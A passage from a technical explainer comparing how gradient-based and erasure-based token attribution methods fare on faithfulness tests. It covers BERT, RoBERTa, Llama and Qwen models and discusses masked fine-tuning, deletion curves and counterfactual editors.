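For n = 1, the true effects have a correlation of 1 with the single erasure effects and −1 with integrated gradients. For n = 2, the two correlations swap. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the estimates, so integrated gradients has a correlation of 1 for pairs even though it predicts 0.5 for removing x and z, five times the true effect.

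A test that removes the top-ranked tokens one after another depends on n in the same way. Ranking by erasure effect removes z first and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, while ranking by integrated gradients removes x or y first and leaves it at 0.9. After two removals, the score is still 0.8 with the erasure ranking but only 0.1 with integrated gradients. Averaged over the whole sequence, integrated gradients does better, even though the erasure ranking used the exact effect of removing each token alone.

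For text, Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow feed-forward network and an LSTM on IMDB film reviews, and each reached 87.3% accuracy. They removed a word by setting all 32 coordinates of its embedding to zero. On the shallow network, which is the nearly linear model mentioned earlier, all the methods reached the maximum correlation for almost every n.

In all their experiments, on both images and text, the correlation for single erasure effects fell steadily as n grew. They recommend single erasures for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or similar methods for effects that involve many features at once. Input-times-gradient was sometimes the gradient method closest to single erasures, for example in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

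These are old and simple text models. In BERT, You et al. found almost no correlation between integrated gradients and the effect of masking single tokens out of attention, although their rescaling of the attributions may have lowered the correlation.

### A classifier trained on masked text

If we mask many tokens and a classifier's performance drops, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, try to avoid this problem by including masked texts in fine-tuning. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. Hase and colleagues had trained on masked texts before, but without covering the whole range of masking rates.

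Training RoBERTa on masked texts did not reduce its average performance on ordinary texts across 16 classification datasets. Madsen and colleagues tested whether masked texts were still unusual inputs for the model by comparing its internal activations on them with those on validation texts. For the models trained on masked texts, the test rarely flagged masked texts as unusual, though it did for a few datasets when every token was masked.

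Their measure of attribution quality works as follows.

1. Compute the attributions and mask the top-ranked tokens, for example the top 10%.
2. Compute the attributions again on the masked text and mask the next 10%.
3. Continue until all tokens are masked, and plot the model's performance at each stage.
4. Do the same with tokens chosen at random, and measure the area between the two curves.

The table gives the area for SST-2 and bAbI-2, a set of artificial questions about short stories. A larger area is better, and a negative area means that random masking did more damage than masking by rank. "Absolute" means that the ranking ignores the sign of the attribution. Recomputing the attributions allows a redundant word to rise in the ranking once the word that duplicated it is masked.

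| Ranking | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |

A removal effect has a sign, so the signed rows matter most here. On SST-2, signed input-times-gradient did worse than random order, and ignoring the sign improved it, so its signs must often have been misleading. For integrated gradients and leave-one-out, ignoring the sign reduced the area by more than half. Integrated gradients achieved 62% of leave-one-out's area on SST-2 and matched leave-one-out on bAbI-2.

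Madsen and colleagues also searched directly for the most damaging order of masking. The search reached 56.4 on SST-2 and 41.1 on bAbI-2, so leave-one-out came close to the best order they found, even though it considers only one token at a time. Recomputing the leave-one-out scores at every stage probably helped.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to input-times-gradient. Madsen and colleagues use its plain form, which has a zero baseline, but the test replaces the word with a mask token, as leave-one-out does. The results do not show how well input-times-gradient would work with the mask embedding as its baseline.

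An older version of the test retrains the model after each round of masking, so that the model can adapt to the missing words. Among absolute rankings, integrated gradients again did better than input-times-gradient on SST-2. On bAbI-2, input-times-gradient did better, with a relative area of 48.1 against 42.0 for integrated gradients, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Retraining changes the model, so the result no longer describes the original model, whose output we wanted to explain.

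### Tests on large language models

Most recent comparisons on large language models come from papers that introduce a rival method, and the researchers may have spent less effort choosing good settings for the two gradient methods than for their own.

Jantsch and colleagues, whose overall results for factual prompts appear above, ran the same zeroing test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with questions about a passage (SQuAD) and with film reviews (IMDb). The score was the probability of the correct next token. They removed tokens only from the passage or the review.

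In each cell, the first number summarizes the probability that remained after removing the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. The second summarizes the probability that remained after keeping only the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better.

| Ranking | Factual prompts | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2, 22.8 | 50.6, 52.4 | 84.4, 85.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 12.6, 21.3 | 34.1, 63.2 | 82.7, 84.3 |
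| Integrated gradients | 9.9, 24.5 | 17.9, 79.5 | 81.3, 92.4 |
| Average attention weight | 6.6, 25.8 | 17.1, 89.5 | 79.9, 91.4 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 5.8, 33.9 | 17.7, 92.5 | 69.3, 99.5 |

Integrated gradients beat input-times-gradient in all six comparisons. Input-times-gradient was clearly better than random order only on SQuAD. On the other two datasets, it was slightly worse than random at choosing which tokens to keep. The average attention weight, which requires no gradients, beat integrated gradients in five of the six comparisons.

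The differences on IMDb are small, perhaps because reviewers express their verdict many times in a long review, so plenty of evidence remains whichever few words we remove. On SQuAD, the answer often depends on a few words of the passage, so a good ranking makes a much larger difference.

This table does not include leave-one-out, but Walker and Ewetz (2025) compare integrated gradients with a form of it in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They measure the effect of each sentence in a prompt by replacing it with end-of-sequence tokens and recording the drop in the log-probability of the generated text. Their integrated gradients use 20 steps and the end-of-sequence embedding as the baseline, so both methods use the same replacement.

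The test of a ranking replaces the prompt's sentences one after another in order of attribution and measures the area under the curve of the output's probability. A smaller area means the probability fell faster. MorehopQA contains long questions that require several steps of reasoning, Facts asks the model to repeat some of the statements in the prompt, and Math consists of word problems.

| Data and model | Direct removal of sentences | Integrated gradients |
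|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.341 | 0.474 |
| MorehopQA, Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.395 |
| Facts, Llama 3 8B | 0.245 | 0.299 |
| Facts, Qwen 3 8B | 0.207 | 0.210 |
| Math, Llama 3 3B | 0.289 | 0.257 |
| Math, Llama 3 8B | 0.285 | 0.429 |
| Math, Qwen 3 4B | 0.238 | 0.310 |
| Math, Qwen 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.204 |

Direct removal gave the better ranking in seven of the eight rows, though the difference of 0.003 on Facts with Qwen is too small to mean much. It gave the worse ranking only on Math with Llama 3 3B, which probably has to do with how these models solve problems.

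A model that reasons step by step may copy a number from the problem into its working and later use that copy. If we remove the sentence containing the number from the problem but keep the working in the context, the answer hardly changes, so the sentence seems unimportant.

Walker and Ewetz correct for this by measuring how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on the sentences generated before it. They set negative values to zero and rescale the rest so the influences on each sentence add up to 1. They then multiply the influences along each chain. If a prompt sentence has an influence of 0.5 on one reasoning step, and that step has an influence of 0.4 on the answer, the chain adds 0.2 to the prompt sentence's influence on the answer.

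On Math with Llama 3 3B, the correction improved direct removal from 0.289 to 0.213 and integrated gradients from 0.257 to 0.229. With it, direct removal was better in all eight rows. The corrected numbers are shares of influence and no longer estimate how far the score would fall.

Some of the weak results for integrated gradients may also come from approximating the integral with too few steps. Walker and Ewetz used 20 steps, and two studies discussed below used 16 and 5, far fewer than the roughly 500 required for Llama and Mistral models in the study of step counts described earlier. We can't tell how much better the exact integral would have done.

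### Tests that favor a particular definition

Liu and colleagues also evaluated all their methods with two tests that did not erase words. The first moved the embeddings a limited distance in the direction an attribution indicated. The plain gradient and its variants did best on this test, and integrated gradients was not consistently better than input-times-gradient. The second blocked the connections with the largest attention weights. Ranking words by attention weight did best on that test, and the other methods were nearly equal.

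Each method did well on tests that shared its definition of importance. For example, the length of the gradient suits a test that allows small moves in any direction. Liu and colleagues advise choosing the definition first, then a method and a test that match it. If importance is defined as the effect of removal, the test should replace tokens with the baseline used for the attribution, and should replace as many tokens as the attribution is meant to describe.

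Walker and Ewetz's results on Math show how much the choice matters. They inserted irrelevant sentences into the problems, so they knew which sentences the model needed. In a second test, they measured the fraction of needed sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. With four needed sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counted if it received between 12.5% and 37.5%.

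On Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients scored 0.582 in this test and direct removal scored 0.230, although direct removal had done slightly better in the deletion test on the same model and data. Integrated gradients also scored higher on two of the other three models. But this test assumes that all needed sentences matter about equally. If removing one of them has a much larger effect than removing the others, a correct list of removal effects will score badly.

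### Keeping more words can improve the score

Some tests remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the attributions. To test sufficiency, for example, we can rescale the attributions to between 0 and 1 and keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its rescaled attribution. We then replace the other embeddings with zeros and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

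Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favors any method with high average scores, because it keeps more words. The results below are for IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a higher sufficiency score is better.

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
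| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers beat both gradient methods only because they left the model with about four times as much text. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.34 without changing the order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve.

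The corrected test was applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with three classification datasets and two that involve writing longer answers. For sufficiency, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients scored almost the same, both averaging 0.504 on one model and averaging 0.467 and 0.458, respectively, on the other. Random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365, so both methods found some useful information.

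Comprehensiveness results differed between the two models. On one, input-times-gradient averaged 0.493, while integrated gradients and random scores both averaged 0.499, so neither method had any advantage over random scores. On the other, input-times-gradient averaged 0.878 and integrated gradients 0.864, compared with 0.779 for random scores.

BoolQ, one of the five datasets, produced most of that second difference. Each score is the effect of removing the chosen words divided by the effect of zeroing the entire input. On BoolQ this ratio was often around 2, because zeroing part of the input changed the output more than zeroing all of it. The ratios on the other four datasets were all below 1. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.549 for input-times-gradient, 0.542 for integrated gradients and 0.502 for random scores.

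Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing token representations and needs many forward passes, changes rank even more. Its average is the lowest of these four methods with BoolQ included (0.766) and the highest without it (0.568). The comparison depends too heavily on one dataset to be good evidence for any ranking of the methods.

Even with Huang and Chan's correction, the test can show whether a method assigns high scores to influential tokens. It can't show whether an estimate of 0.3 corresponds to a drop of 0.3 in the score, because it measures the size of the output's change but not its direction, and the rescaling changes the sizes of the attributions.

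### Replacing words with natural text

All the removals above produce texts that a language model would rarely encounter. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unlikely such texts are under the language model Gemma-2b. They computed the model's negative log-likelihood for 200 original SST-2 sentences and called an altered sentence unnatural if its value was higher than those of 99% of the originals.

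For the instruction-tuned version of the model, 93% to 99% of the sentences with mask tokens were unnatural by this definition, depending on which attribution method had chosen the tokens. The range was 20% to 81% when the tokens were deleted and 63% to 81% when they were hidden from attention. All these figures were below 3% for a version fine-tuned on SST-2, but this may only mean that fine-tuning had made the model worse at recognizing unusual text.

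Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model, the editor, to produce natural replacements. It learned to restore sentences with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, given each sentence's label. They then used the editor to test an attribution method.

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions.
2. Give the editor the masked sentence and the class that the classifier ranked second, and let it fill the gaps so that the text fits this class.
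3. If the classifier's prediction does not change, mask another 10% and try again, up to a limit of 50%.

The method that needs the smallest average percentage does best. With natural replacements, the share of unusual sentences for the instruction-following model fell to between 1% and 11%.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested 200 texts from each of three datasets with three editors. The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over the editors. "Erasure" is the effect of zeroing one token at a time.

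| Ranking | Fine-tuned: SST-2, IMDB, AG News | Instruction-following: SST-2, IMDB, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 35.2, 33.3, 42.6 | 41.1, 43.2, 43.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 41.0, 36.3, 43.3 | 43.2, 41.6, 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1, 43.4, 44.8 | 44.7, 43.5, 43.2 |
| Length of the gradient | 33.5, 30.6, 44.0 | 41.2, 42.8, 44.5 |
| Random | 45.0, 43.2, 44.7 | 44.6, 45.8, 43.1 |

Here input-times-gradient does better than integrated gradients in five of the six columns. Liu, Madsen, Jantsch and their colleagues found the opposite. Integrated gradients is about as good as random order in every column except the one for the instruction-following model on IMDB. For the instruction-following model on AG News, no method differs meaningfully from random order.

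The implementation of integrated gradients, which used only five steps and a zero baseline, probably explains part of this. To attribute the difference between two classes, the researchers also computed attributions for each class separately, divided each list by its length, and subtracted one from the other.

Normalizing each class's scores before subtracting them can remove the difference being measured. Suppose that two tokens contribute 3 and 4 to the output for the first class, and 0.3 and 0.4 to the output for the second. The true differences are 2.7 and 3.6. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length turns both into 0.6 and 0.8, so subtracting gives zero for both tokens. For input-times-gradient and erasure, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh subtracted the values without normalizing them.

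The length of the gradient probably does well because the editor can put any word into a gap. A token therefore ranks highly if some replacement for it would change the prediction, even if removing it would do little. In "a fine film", for example, the editor could replace "a" with "hardly a", if the gap allows it. The length of the gradient suits this test because it is not tied to the direction toward zero.

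The counterfactual test therefore avoids unnatural text by measuring something other than removal. It also depends on the editor, which may find a shortcut that flips the prediction without revealing much about the original decision. But on the instruction-following model, the rankings of the attribution methods were similar across the three editors, while the rankings from deletion, masking and the other ordinary removals agreed poorly. On the fine-tuned model, all the ways of replacing tokens gave similar rankings.

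### Checking the estimates on a particular prompt

Published results vary so much with the model, the data and the test that it is often better to check the estimates on the prompt we want to explain. We can easily adapt Ancona and colleagues' test with n = 1. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, we can erase 50 randomly chosen tokens one at a time, which takes 51 forward passes, and compare the measured effects with the estimates. Comparing the values directly, as well as computing their correlation, also shows whether the estimates are systematically too large or too small.

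A random sample is likely to miss the important tokens when there are few of them. If only three of the 1,000 tokens matter, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 86% of the time. We should also erase the tokens with the largest estimates. This replaces their estimates with measured effects, but it won't reveal an important token whose estimate is near zero because of saturation.

For long prompts, faster forms of leave-one-out can help with gradient saturation. For example, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's paragraph-first approach avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on gradients. It can still miss a fact that appears in two paragraphs, unless we also remove both together.
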